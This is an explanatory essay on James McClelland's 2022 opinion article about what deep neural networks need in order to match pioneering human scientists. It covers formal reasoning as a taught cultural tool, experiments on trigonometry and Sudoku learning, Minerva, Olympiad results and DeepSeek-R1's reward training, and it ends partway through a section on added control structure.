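# James McClelland's "Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks" (2022)

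## The question McClelland asked in 2022

In the four-page opinion article *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* (2022), the cognitive scientist James L. McClelland asks what artificial neural networks would need to do what pioneering scientists and mathematicians do. These networks are computer programs loosely inspired by the brain, and they produced most of the AI breakthroughs of the preceding decade. McClelland argues that they must learn to use the tools of thought that people have invented, such as algebra, diagrams and proof, in roughly the way students learn them, and must also learn to work toward explicit goals. He suspects that working toward goals may require network designs that nobody has come up with yet.

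*Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the article online on 2 November 2022 and in print that December (volume 26, number 12, pages 1047–1050). It is a Forum piece in "Looking Forward", the journal's 25th-anniversary series. McClelland offers an argument with two worked examples and a challenge for the next 25 years, but he ran no experiment and built no model for the article.

McClelland writes that today's neural networks lack something, though he has spent most of his career arguing for the approach. With the psychologist David Rumelhart, he led the group behind *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP), the two 1986 volumes that made the case for neural networks as models of the mind. When he wrote the 2022 article, he worked at Stanford University and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

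### Symbols, connections and the transformer

From the late 1950s through the 1970s, most cognitive psychologists treated the mind as something like a digital computer that applies rules to symbols. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, illustrate this symbolic approach with a procedure for forming the English past tense: retrieve the sounds of the verb, attach "-ed", then adjust the ending to fit the verb's last sound. The procedure is attractive because it depends only on a word being a verb, so it can be applied even to verbs the speaker has never met. But "go" becomes "went", so the theorist has to add a separate memory for exceptions. Verbs like "keep" are a further problem, because "kept" partly follows the rule. Meaning also affects how people parse sentences, even where grammar should be enough. In "The birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars",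 readers attach the binoculars to the seeing. If the two nouns trade places, readers attach them to the birdwatcher, and the sentence gets a different structure although every word keeps its grammatical category.

Connectionism, which McClelland's group called parallel distributed processing, is the view that thinking arises from many simple connected units whose connection strengths are learned. Each unit multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds it by the strength ("weight") of the connection, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the total. The weights store everything the network has learned. In the most common form of training, a program gives the network an input, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this process, often hundreds of thousands of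 times.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry describes a network that Rumelhart and McClelland trained to produce the past tense of verbs. They trained it first on a set rich in irregular verbs and later on 460 verbs, most of them regular. It learned those verbs in about 200 rounds without being given a rule, and did fairly well on new ones. Along the way it produced forms like "broked", the kind of mistake children make. It also failed on some new regular verbs, which the critics Steven Pinker and Alan Prince took as a sign that networks match patterns well but cannot master general rules. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had made a broader version of this objection in 1988, about thought as a whole. One would expect the objection to be strongest for mathematics, which is part of what makes McClelland's choice of target interesting.

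The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. Earlier language networks read one word at a time and compressed what they had read into a fixed-length list of numbers, so they tended to lose long contexts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped word-by-word processing and relied entirely on attention, a mechanism that lets each word draw directly on the others. The resulting system beat the best earlier ones at English-to-German translation and took much less time to train.

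McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, explain attention with the sentence "John hit the ball with the bat". To settle which kind of bat this is, the network computes a query from "bat": a list of numbers, which it compares with the list that stands for each other word. Every comparison gives a similarity score *s*. The network turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by the formula

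wⱼ = exp(g·sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(g·sₖ),

where *g* is a scale factor and the sum runs over all the words in the context. It then adds up the words' lists, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose *g* is 1, "hit" scores 3, "with" scores 2, and the four remaining words score 0. Then "hit" gets a weight of about 0.64, "with" about 0.23 and each of the others about 0.03, so the blend that reaches "bat" is mostly about hitting, and the baseball bat wins. A transformer runs many such queries side by side and repeats the process over several layers. Training shapes the queries; no programmer writes them.

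McClelland saw in this Rumelhart's old idea that every part of an input should help determine how to interpret every other part. In a later talk, *Capturing Intelligence in Brains and Machines*, he went further and described current AI models as driven by the principles of the 1986 volumes.

### The ability he wants to capture

In the 2022 article, McClelland asks whether such systems will ever capture the abilities behind the achievements of pioneering mathematicians and scientists. He begins by raising the question of whether they are on the way to true intelligence or are "mindless statistical machines", but declines to answer it because he thinks neither a yes-or-no verdict nor sorting the systems into poorly defined categories helps. His own question is better, if only because people can check a good part of the answer.

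McClelland defines the target as the ability to recognize "an unsolved problem or untapped opportunity" and then to address or exploit it through a process that may take weeks or years. Newton, Darwin and Rumelhart each found a problem and then set out to solve it. Newton surmised that gravity might explain both the fall of an apple and the orbits of smaller heavenly bodies around larger ones. Darwin realized that the traits of organisms might have evolved, and he was dissatisfied with other people's explanations. Rumelhart saw that neural networks, though appealing, had no method for learning arbitrary nonlinear computations, roughly those in which the effect of one input depends on the others. His work on that problem helped to establish backpropagation, the error-correcting training method described above. In 2022, McClelland judged that no artificial system could do this, because human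 designers still identified the problem and organized the effort.

The standard is very high, and most people never meet it. McClelland defends it by saying that people use the same abilities on a smaller scale whenever they reason explicitly or work through a problem. If he is right, how a person or a machine handles an ordinary logic puzzle is evidence about what Newton did. But he asserts this continuity without arguing for it, and there is some reason to doubt it, because someone can be very good at solving exam problems and have no sense of which unsolved problem is worth two years of work.

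McClelland himself had been less sure how much self-direction discovery requires. In *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?*, an essay from around 2021 prompted by the film *Ex Machina*, he discusses AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In his view, AlphaGo had no will of its own, yet it played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that no human had anticipated. He therefore wondered how much autonomy innovation strictly requires. He thought that deciding to look for an explanation of something puzzling might require some autonomy, but not the kind that would set a machine against its makers.

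### Microstructure and macrostructure

McClelland points out that the term "neural network" describes only a system's microstructure, the neuron-like units it consists of. The system's macrostructure, the way its parts are organized, also matters. Transformers and the older word-by-word networks have much the same microstructure but very different macrostructures, and McClelland credits recent achievements to the transformer's macrostructure.

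The terms "macrostructure" and "microstructure" go back to the PDP volumes, where they meant something a little different. In the opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton used "macrostructure" for the flow of thought over seconds and minutes, in which ideas come, seem promising and get dropped. The microstructure was what happened inside each step of that flow, at perhaps two or three steps a second. They accepted that macrostructure existed, but regarded theories at that level as approximate descriptions of what emerges from the units below. By 2022 McClelland was treating macrostructure as something designers have to get right in its own terms. The ability he found missing, the orderly pursuit of a goal through many steps, belongs to the slow sequential flow that the 1986 chapter had mentioned but mostly left alone.

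In the 2022 article, McClelland still expects graded, many-layered neural networks to be central to capturing the intuitive part of advanced thought. The 1986 chapter argues that people are smarter than machines because the brain suits tasks in which many imprecise constraints apply at once. McClelland's own example is reaching for a small knob on a cluttered desk. He had to avoid a coffee cup and a computer terminal while moving only as his arm allowed, and he ended up holding the knob with his hand completely upside down, without having planned to. He thinks the intuitive side of science is closer to this than to logic. In the *Ex Machina* essay, he agrees with the mathematician Henri Poincaré that we prove by logic and discover by intuition, and adds that formal thinking is not the natural mode of human thought and can even get in intuition's way.

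McClelland thinks transformers are "unlikely to be enough" to capture the full range of advanced human cognitive abilities, even with additional senses and a more human-like memory. He argues that they need an education in formal thinking, and at the time they still had trouble building arguments that required a series of intermediate steps. They were also trained mostly to predict one part of their input from another or to maximize reward, objectives that human programmers had chosen. These reasons don't prove that a transformer could never do the job, and McClelland doesn't claim that they do.

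### Where the argument came from

The remark about senses and memory refers to *Placing language in an integrated understanding system* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2020), the paper that explains attention with the baseball bat. McClelland and colleagues argue there that people use language to build a representation of a situation. For example, someone who reads that John spread jam on bread, and that the knife had been in poison, concludes that John may die if he eats the bread. Most language models of the time learned from text alone and could not retain new information. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, could use a new word properly within a passage but lost it once the passage was gone, as would a patient without the medial temporal lobe, the part of the brain that quickly stores new experiences. As a remedy, McClelland and colleagues sketch a system with linked parts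 for objects, language and context, plus a fast-learning store modelled on the medial temporal lobe.

They had some evidence that richer experience helps. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an artificial agent in a virtual room to lift 20 objects but to put only ten of them in a particular place. When told to put the other ten there, the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time. Agents that learned from a flat grid or from still images generalized significantly worse. Throughout his work, McClelland prefers to improve a network's experience before building in rules when it fails to generalize. The result fits that preference, although moving objects around a room is very different from doing mathematics.

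The 2022 article is about two gaps in the 2020 paper. The 2020 paper only briefly discusses how its approach might extend from concrete situations, such as a cat on a mat, to laws, belief systems and scientific theories. It also leaves to future work the subsystem that would guide all the others, a job the frontal lobes do in people.

McClelland took up abstract thought first. His 2021 conference abstract, *Are People Still Smarter than Machines? If so, why?*, returns to the question that opened the 1986 volumes. He agrees with the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues that machines still had a long way to go, but disagrees about why. Lake's group stressed what people have built in from the start, while McClelland stresses culture and experience, above all the formal systems that cultures construct, from the counting numbers to quantum theory, and the instruction and explanation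 that pass them on. In a talk titled *Are People Still Smarter than Machines?*, he called it an open question whether the remaining shortcomings demand a radically different approach.

Goals play no real part in the 2021 abstract, but they do in the *Ex Machina* essay, where McClelland compares the AI of the day with Dana, an imaginary PhD student. Dana acquires tools of thought through courses and discussion, settles on a research problem with an adviser, and gradually takes charge of it, while AlphaGo and GPT-3 improve on a measure specified by their designers. In the essay, McClelland already treats identifying and solving new problems, the target of the 2022 article, as the hallmark of intelligence. The 2022 article mainly adds a proposal to train networks on goal-directed activity, starting with everyday situations and working up to science, and the suggestion that training may not be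 enough.

### The argument in four premises

McClelland is more confident in some parts of his argument than in others. He says he starts from the premise that formal thought is a cultural invention. He writes "must" about education and goals but only "may" about new architectures, and he calls his expectation of several such innovations a hunch. His inference from people to machines looks weakest. Even if people can learn mathematics only by being taught, a machine might learn it another way, such as through massive search or reward for correct proofs.

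1. Systematic thought, meaning thought that uses formal systems such as those of logic, mathematics and computer science, is a human cultural invention. People become able to use it through immersion in educational systems that promote it.
2. To approach the abilities of pioneering scientists, neural networks therefore need similar experience. They must learn the tools of thought, and human-like ways of using them, from the mixture of prose, diagrams and formulas in which people teach them.
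3. Networks must also engage in explicit goal-directed thinking: they must represent a goal and its constraints, check their progress against them, and organize their steps, including subgoals, to reach the goal.
4. Experience alone may not produce this kind of thinking. In people it depends on connected regions of the frontal and parietal lobes that coordinate the rest of the brain, and artificial systems may need architectures beyond the transformer to match it.

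## Formal reasoning as a cultural invention that must be taught

Exact counting is one of the simplest formal systems, yet people don't seem to be born with it. In his 2021 abstract, McClelland cites a 2004 study by Peter Gordon, which found that indigenous Amazonians whose language lacked number words understood approximate quantity but not exact number. Developmental psychologists, by contrast, had often proposed that children already possess the principles behind counting. McClelland adds that number systems vary widely across cultures, which suggests that cultures construct them and children have to learn them.

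In *The Evolved System for Conceptual Understanding*, the psychologist David Geary (2026) comes to much the same view from evolutionary theory. He thinks people evolved a sense of rough amounts, which many animals share, but nothing else specific to formal mathematics. Children learn about objects and other people through play, but they don't do algebra for fun, so their experience of it has to come mostly from instruction. The details of that instruction matter. Many American textbooks print most sums in the form 15 + 18 = ?, and pupils who practise on them often conclude that "=" means "now work it out". They then struggle with problems such as 6 + 3 = _ − 1. Practice with sums such as 10 = 7 + 3 helps them see that the sign means equality.

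### Rules in the head or tools from the culture

Fodor and Pylyshyn start from ordinary thought. Anyone who understands "Anna pushed Ben" can also understand "Ben pushed Anna" without learning it separately. They explain this by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, which the mind combines by rules that depend only on form. Anyone with the parts and the rule for the first thought can therefore form the second. A network that merely learns associations might acquire one and not the other. A designer could build a network that avoids this, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that it would only implement a symbol system, much as a chip runs a program, and that the explanation would lie in the symbol system. On this view, schools that teach algebra rely on a capacity pupils already have.

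In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake and three colleagues argue instead that machines should begin with some of the knowledge that infants seem to have about objects and other people. They call this knowledge start-up software. They argue for it partly because people learn faster than machines. A person can learn an Atari video game by watching an expert for two minutes, while the networks of the time needed vastly more experience.

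McClelland agrees that advanced reasoning requires systematic thinking, but he thinks people learn to think this way. He believes only those with advanced education, or other practice in formally structured thinking, can do it in an abstract and general way.

In the 2022 article, McClelland also disputes what formal systems are. He accepts that categories and rules are central to them, but says the rules serve to describe idealized objects (such as a line with no width) and to let people infer unknown properties from known ones. He points to textbooks, which often mix words, diagrams and formulas even in passages they present as proofs. This doesn't quite refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who could answer that reading a textbook requires the capacity they were describing.

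### A proof by sliding triangles

McClelland illustrates this with a proof of the Pythagorean theorem from a 2008 paper by the psychologist Roger Shepard. For example, a right triangle might have shorter sides of 3 and 4 and a longest side, *c*, of unknown length. Four copies of it fit without overlapping inside a square with sides of 3 + 4 = 7 and an area of 49. Each triangle has an area of ½ × 3 × 4 = 6, so together they cover 24 and leave 49 − 24 = 25 uncovered, however they are arranged.

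In Shepard's first arrangement, the triangles pair up into two rectangles and leave two smaller squares uncovered, with sides of 3 and 4. Their areas, 9 and 16, add up to 25. Sliding the triangles into the four corners of the large square leaves a single tilted figure uncovered, and each of its four sides is the longest side of a triangle. If the figure is a square, its area is *c*², so *c*² = 25 and *c* = 5.

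Several of these steps rely on the reader seeing that the triangles fit, that the gaps in the first arrangement are squares, and that sliding a triangle doesn't change its area. Shepard even shows this way that the tilted figure is a square, by noting that it looks the same after a quarter turn. A sceptical reader could use a rule instead. Where a corner of the figure touches the large square, three angles add up to 180 degrees, and the two that belong to triangles add up to 90, so the third must also be 90. The area formulas and the subtraction are rules too. The calculation with 3 and 4 proves the result for only one triangle, but the sliding doesn't depend on those lengths, so the theorem follows. In symbols, (*a* + *b*)² − 4 × ½*ab* = *a*² + *b*².

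In *The Unit Circle as a Grounded Conceptual Structure in Pre-Calculus Trigonometry* (2017), Mickey and McClelland call this proof intuitively compelling for people who already appreciate that moving a shape preserves its area, though making it rigorous takes care. They also note that Shepard does not emphasize learning or cultural convention. This seems to me to complicate McClelland's use of the example. The proof is good evidence that mathematics involves more than manipulating symbols, but people may need very little schooling to sense that a triangle keeps its size when it slides.

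### Trigonometry with and without a picture

The 2017 work offers better evidence, because it compares two ways of teaching the same facts. One such fact is that cos(−θ) = cos(θ). As a bare rule it looks arbitrary, since sin(−θ) = −sin(θ). Both rules can be explained with the unit circle, which has radius 1 and is centered at (0, 0). An angle is a rotation from the circle's rightmost point, counter-clockwise if positive and clockwise if negative. The cosine and sine are the horizontal and vertical positions of the point where the rotation ends. Rotations of 70 and −70 degrees end at mirror-image points above and below the horizontal axis, so the cosine stays the same and the sine changes sign.

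Stanford undergraduates found some trigonometry problems surprisingly hard. The full report, *Grounding mathematics in an integrated conceptual structure, part I* (2025), describes 50 students who had taken an average of nearly four courses involving trigonometry. Given four possible answers, they got only 36% of the simplest cos(−θ) problems right. Most errors came from moving the minus sign to the front, which works for sine.

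Mickey and McClelland then gave 35 students a short lesson on the unit circle and another 35 a parallel lesson on rules. Both groups improved about equally on the kinds of problem the lessons covered. On other kinds, the circle group gained 16% and the rule group 3%. The 50 students from the earlier study, who had no lesson, gained 6% from their first block of problems to their second. Yet the rules, with ordinary arithmetic, were enough to solve every problem. For cos(−40 − 180), a student could remove the minus signs to get cos(40 + 180), then apply the rule for adding 180 degrees to get −cos(40). If people naturally applied rules by their form, the rule lesson should have carried over better to the other kinds of problem.

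Students who had the circle lesson reported using both the circle and the rules more often afterwards, and a third study of 64 students suggested that many had come to treat a rule as a statement about positions on the circle. However, neither version of the lesson fully eliminated the minus-sign error, and students who began near chance gained less from the circle. When Mickey and McClelland tried the circle lesson informally on 17 pupils at Palo Alto High School, all but one started near chance, and the average gain was only 6%. Mickey, Kreisel and colleagues later developed a longer curriculum for students new to the subject, and many of these students learned the material and still knew it two or three weeks later.

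### One Sudoku lesson for 271 adults

In *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, Nam and McClelland (2024) tested the link between schooling and systematic thought more directly. They recruited adults online in the United States, screened out 1,714 who knew Sudoku, and kept 271 who apparently didn't. In Sudoku, the player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The participants had to learn a single technique. If a column still needs a 1, and every other empty cell in the column shares a row or a box with an existing 1, then the 1 must go in the remaining cell. In each puzzle, a second digit appeared as often as the right one but left another cell open, so participants couldn't find the answer by counting digits.

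The tutorial used one puzzle and referred to particular digits and coloured cells, with no general rule or hint that the method would work elsewhere. Participants then practised on 25 puzzles with the same target cell and the same small set of digits in the critical roles. They could try each puzzle as often as they liked and received an explanation after every error. The 64 test puzzles varied the digits, the position of the target cell, and whether the method had to be applied along a row or a column. Participants had one attempt and two minutes for each, and received no explanations.

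Only 88 of the 271 met the criterion for "solvers", a predicted accuracy above 80% by the last practice puzzle. Most of the others ended up choosing between the two frequent digits and were right half the time. A statistical model of the solvers' answers suggests that 35% of them used a successful method from the first practice puzzle and about 94% by the tenth. New digits did not reduce their accuracy or speed. Switching between rows and columns slowed them at first, from roughly 20 seconds to 24, with a small and short-lived loss of accuracy.

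Nam and McClelland also asked participants to explain their method. Independent raters judged 79% of the consistent solvers' explanations valid, compared with 12% of the consistent guessers'. Solvers who explained their method clearly did slightly worse in practice than those who explained it unclearly (87% against 92%), but better on the test (95% against 92%). A quarter of the consistent solvers gave vague or incomplete explanations, so it seems possible to have a general method without being able to state it well.

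Forty people reported having taken neither algebra nor geometry in high school, and none of them became solvers. At the overall success rate, about 13 of them would have become solvers.

### Schooling or general ability?

Nam and McClelland didn't assign anyone to take algebra. People who reason well may be more likely both to take mathematics courses and to learn a Sudoku technique, in which case the courses need not have helped them learn it. Nam and McClelland discuss this possibility. Performance on tasks like theirs, which require keeping several relations in mind, correlates strongly with general intelligence, and efforts to train the underlying mental capacities often fail to carry over to new tasks. But scores on tests of abstract reasoning rose dramatically over the last century, and many researchers credit the spread of education. Nam and McClelland suspect that ability and schooling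 strengthen each other. I find that plausible, but their data can't separate the effects of the two.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could also object that their claim was about ordinary thought and language. Someone who fails at Sudoku still understands "Ben pushed Anna", and everyone in the experiment needed that sort of understanding to follow the tutorial. The participants who solved the puzzles even seem to fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture of the mind, since they treated digits as interchangeable fillers of a role. Nam and McClelland suggest a partial reconciliation, in which people may have built-in learning systems that support near-universal abilities such as language, while explicit reasoning about several abstract relations depends at least partly on education. That would preserve McClelland's premise about *formal* thought, but the Sudoku result could then no longer be used to show how systematic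 thought in general arises.

Nam and McClelland also trained a neural network, of a type that can reach expert level at Sudoku, on the narrow range of puzzles from their practice phase. It needed about 100,000 presentations, drawn from 300 different puzzles, and then failed completely when new digits took the critical roles. The comparison with the adults needs care because they had used digits for decades, whereas nothing in the network's training indicated that an unpractised digit works like the others.

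Broader training can change how networks generalize. Andrew Lampinen, who wrote an early paper on mathematics learning with McClelland, describes an example in *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, an essay in his newsletter *The Infinite Faculty*. Researchers trained a transformer on versions of a simple prediction task. With few versions, it behaved as if it had memorized them, but with enough variety it switched to a method that worked on new versions. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports that training across many small tasks can give networks a human-like ability to recombine familiar parts. The Sudoku network's failure is therefore better evidence of the effects of narrow experience than of the limits of networks in general, which is roughly the conclusion McClelland would want.

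### Networks that learn from mathematical writing

McClelland's second premise is that networks need experience like that of students. Some of his earlier work followed this idea quite literally. He describes networks that learned to count by imitating a skilled counter, who first announced the task. In general, the more number tasks a network had already learned, the faster it learned others. These models still didn't account for everything that children do with numbers.

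For advanced mathematics, the 2022 article cites Minerva, a Google system that Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues described that year in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They further trained PaLM, Google's general language model, on scientific papers and web pages rich in mathematics, keeping the formulas intact. Minerva wrote its solutions in words and formulas, without a calculator. The largest version of PaLM had solved 8.8% of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and the extra training raised this to 33.6%. When they had Minerva produce many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, the score reached 50.3%.

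The rise from 8.8% to 33.6% is good evidence that training on human mathematical writing helps a network. It is less clear whether this training counts as immersion in anything like a school. In its extra training, Minerva only predicted text, with no teacher to explain its mistakes and no diagrams to look at or draw. McClelland wanted to add vision and the ability to manipulate diagrams, so that networks could use intuitions like those in Shepard's proof.

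### The Olympiad and the argument over symbols

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, later provided a rough test. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 essay by Lampinen, compares AI results from two years of the competition. DeepMind's 2024 system worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and a language model then guided a search through possible steps. The system reached the silver-medal level. In 2025, a system that reasoned entirely in ordinary language reached the gold-medal level, as did several language models.

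Lampinen reads this as support for connectionism. He traces the idea to a chapter of the 1986 PDP volumes. According to that chapter, people are good at recognizing patterns but not especially good at logic, so they use symbols on paper to turn a hard problem into a series of easy ones. For example, few people can multiply 47 by 36 at a glance, but most can work out the small products and add them up. With practice, people partly internalize such a system. Lampinen thinks current AI uses symbols in the same way, as tools for an intelligence that is not itself a symbol system. He grants that the newer systems probably wrote equations or programs and may have used symbolic software to check results, but says mathematicians do so too.

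The Olympiad comparison is a weak experiment. Language models in general and training with rewards for correct reasoning both advanced in the year between the two systems, so the change of language may not explain the better result. Lean is also a human-invented tool of thought. The 2025 result does show that a system can reach this level without having to express each step in a formal language, which fits McClelland's point about the mixed language of textbooks. It doesn't show that networks need human mathematics, because the systems of both years had learned from it.

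Lampinen is arguing against people who credit such successes to neuro-symbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit symbolic programs. Joshua Tenenbaum, one of Lake's co-authors in 2017, defends a position of this kind. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) doubts that training on ever more text is enough to produce superhuman AI, which he sees as the hope behind the recent surge of commercial investment. He wants to combine language with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models of cognition. A probabilistic program is code that describes how a situation might have come about, including the role of chance, and a Bayesian model updates the probabilities of hypotheses in proportion to the evidence. The two sides could agree about every component of a system, but a neuro-symbolic reading of the Olympiad treats the formal checker and any code that a model writes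 as part of what does the reasoning, while Lampinen treats them as tools the model uses.

*How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) asks whether language might help create human-like intelligence, a possibility closer to McClelland's view. Researchers used to treat language as a problem for a sufficiently intelligent system to solve. If language does help create such intelligence, the culturally acquired tools that matter would include ordinary language as well as algebra and proof, and training on text would give a model more of a human education than it appears to.

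Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that a network this good at mathematics has simply come to implement a symbol system. Lampinen answers that an implementation of exact rules should be reliably systematic, and neither people nor language models are. In his first study, people who had worked through examples of basic group theory performed near chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish flawed proofs. Errors alone don't settle the question, since someone following exact rules with a poor memory would make mistakes too. His better evidence is that the subject matter of an argument affects how both people and language models judge its logic, which shouldn't happen if they were following rules that depend only on form.

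## Explicit goal-directed thinking and what it requires

McClelland thought that even systems like Minerva lacked explicit goal-directed thinking, which guides human thought in ways that no neural network yet captured.

### Objectives, instructions and goals

McClelland credits most of the success of neural networks in 2022 to the programmers who chose the networks' learning objectives and arranged their experience. An objective such as accurate prediction guides training, but the trained network need not contain any description of that objective.

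A network can also respond to a stated goal. If a user asks a language model for a cheerful letter and then a formal one, it will write two different letters. McClelland thinks being goal-directed takes more than this. The model may write both letters without comparing them with the request.

McClelland describes explicit goal-directed thinking as having several parts. People represent a goal and the constraints on reaching it, and judge how far their current situation meets them. They organize their activity toward the goal and try again after a failure. They form general rules and subgoals, explain these to others, and improve by working together, practicing and teaching themselves. For the repeated attempts, McClelland cites a 1958 theory of problem solving by Allen Newell and colleagues, pioneers of the rival symbolic approach. He doesn't say how many of the parts a system must have,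 so asking which parts it has is more useful than asking whether it qualifies.

AlphaGo had some of what goal-directed thinking requires. During a game it looked ahead through possible continuations and estimated its chance of winning from each, and it improved by playing against itself. But its designers had fixed the goal, and it could not explain why a move was good. GPT-3, by contrast, could be given a new goal by anyone in plain words, and it could state a general rule or explain a method. But it had no regular step for checking what it had written against the goal and starting again.

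McClelland's example of a child building a toy ice cream parlor from Lego can illustrate every part of explicit goal-directed thinking. Suppose the roof keeps falling in. The child sees this, works out that the walls must be the same height, tells a friend, and builds the walls first next time. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lego spaceship to distinguish checking whether two bricks hold together from judging whether the whole build is going well. A child who makes the second kind of judgment may give up on the wheels and finish the rest of the ship. AlphaGo could not revise its goal in this way, though it could abandon a line of play.

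### Two x's in every row

McClelland asks his readers to try a "two-not-touch" puzzle. The player must place two x's in every row, column and region of a ten-by-ten grid divided into irregular regions. No two x's may touch, even diagonally.

If one region consists of three cells in column 3, in rows 4, 5 and 6, its two x's must go in rows 4 and 6, because x's in neighboring cells would touch. Column 3 then has both its x's, so its other eight cells must stay empty. The x's also rule out the cells they touch in columns 2 and 4, which are the ten cells in rows 3 to 7. This region therefore settles 20 of the grid's 100 cells, though one at the edge of the grid would settle fewer.

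Some players will notice a more general rule: if a region lies entirely within one column, the rest of that column must be empty. The rule is useful even when the player can't yet place an x. In a straight five-cell region, the x's could occupy any of six pairs of cells, but the column's other five cells are empty in every case.

This suggests a subgoal of finding all the cells that cannot contain an x and marking them with a dot. The instructions never mention dots, and a dot doesn't place an x, but eventually some row will have only two open cells left. A player who has discovered this method can explain it in a sentence, and the listener can use it on every puzzle of this kind. McClelland puts his readers in the listener's position by inviting them to look for the method and then explaining it.

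Finding a problem worth solving mattered to Newton and Darwin, but a player can do very well at the puzzle without doing so, because the puzzle supplies the goal and the constraints.

### Practice and the brain's control network

McClelland proposes two ways for networks to acquire this kind of thinking, one of which is learning. Young children bake cookies, play games and build things with other people, and they talk about what everyone is trying to do. He thinks that if networks took part in such activities before moving on to science, they "may eventually learn" to be explicitly goal-directed.

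The other is architecture. McClelland cites a 2020 review by the neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues, who link the control network in people's frontal and parietal lobes to many kinds of demanding task and to the ability to assemble the pieces of a mental operation. He also agrees with Jacob Russin and colleagues, whose 2020 paper is titled *Deep learning needs a prefrontal cortex*. This work is the background to his hunch about new architectures.

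The brain evidence supports the need for control better than the need for a new design. Damage or activity in a particular region can show where people's brains do this work, but not that a transformer couldn't learn to do it with its existing parts, or by writing out its steps and reading them back.

### How reward produced checking and backtracking

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of steps before answering, are the most direct test of the hunch. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) described in detail how it trained one.

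DeepSeek started with a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. It gave the model questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic, and asked it to write its reasoning before its answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded each attempt separately for a correct answer and for following the format, and nobody marked the individual steps.

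The program then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If *r* is an attempt's reward, its score is

A = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the reward for format. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the steps in the correct attempts and less likely to write those in the wrong ones, and it limits how far one update can go. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each.

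The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it began to check its results, try alternative approaches and revisit earlier steps. In one example, after several lines of algebra on an equation with nested square roots, it wrote "wait" and returned to the beginning to re-examine each step.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model trained in this way, meets several parts of McClelland's definition. It works from a stated goal, judges its progress, forms intermediate results and makes repeated attempts. It was worse at explaining itself to others, because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. For the released version, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, even though that reward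 slightly lowered performance. R1-Zero was also only partly self-taught, since it learned from its own attempts but people chose the questions and the reward.

The result weakens the contrast between a learning objective and explicit goal-directed thinking. Programmers still set the objective, but it did not include checking or backtracking. The model developed both because they helped it get the right answer.

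### Closer to practice than to a new design

DeepSeek changed an existing model's weights but not its architecture, so it did not create a new macrostructure in McClelland's 2022 sense. The training fits his learning route better, but not exactly, since the model worked alone on problems with known answers and started with mathematics instead of the cookies in his example.

It also did not start from scratch. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examines why some language models gain more than others from reward. Models improved more if they already tended to verify their work, backtrack, set subgoals and reason backwards from the goal. Models that lacked these habits made significant gains after a small amount of extra training on them. In Countdown, an arithmetic game, verification and backtracking mattered most. Reward seems to strengthen habits that a model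 must first learn elsewhere, most obviously from human writing, which is fairly similar to schooling followed by practice.

The order of practice can also matter. If every attempt at a question fails, all the attempts receive the same score, and the model learns nothing about how to succeed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AdaC-GRPO* when they trained a small model on pictures of Sudoku puzzles. They therefore chose groups of puzzles that the model currently solved between 30% and 80% of the time, a range they named after the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology. Overall accuracy rose to 58.6%, compared with 42.7% for the standard method, and accuracy on the hardest puzzles rose from near zero to 21.9%. McClelland's idea of starting with easy situations and working up looks sensible here, although his reasons were about children.

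Written steps can greatly improve a model's ability to solve logic puzzles. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 0.33% of them with its reasoning turned off and 27% at the highest setting. Waugh also let models make moves one at a time and use a program to check which rule they had broken, so they didn't have to do all the checking themselves. On 84 of the puzzles, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 20.2% to 56.0%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the size of the differences is still informative.

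### The case for added structure

The best argument for building control into a model is that earlier language models failed to use relevant knowledge while planning. Asked to plan a route through a building, they often moved between rooms that had no connecting door, although they could identify the same move as impossible when asked about it separately.

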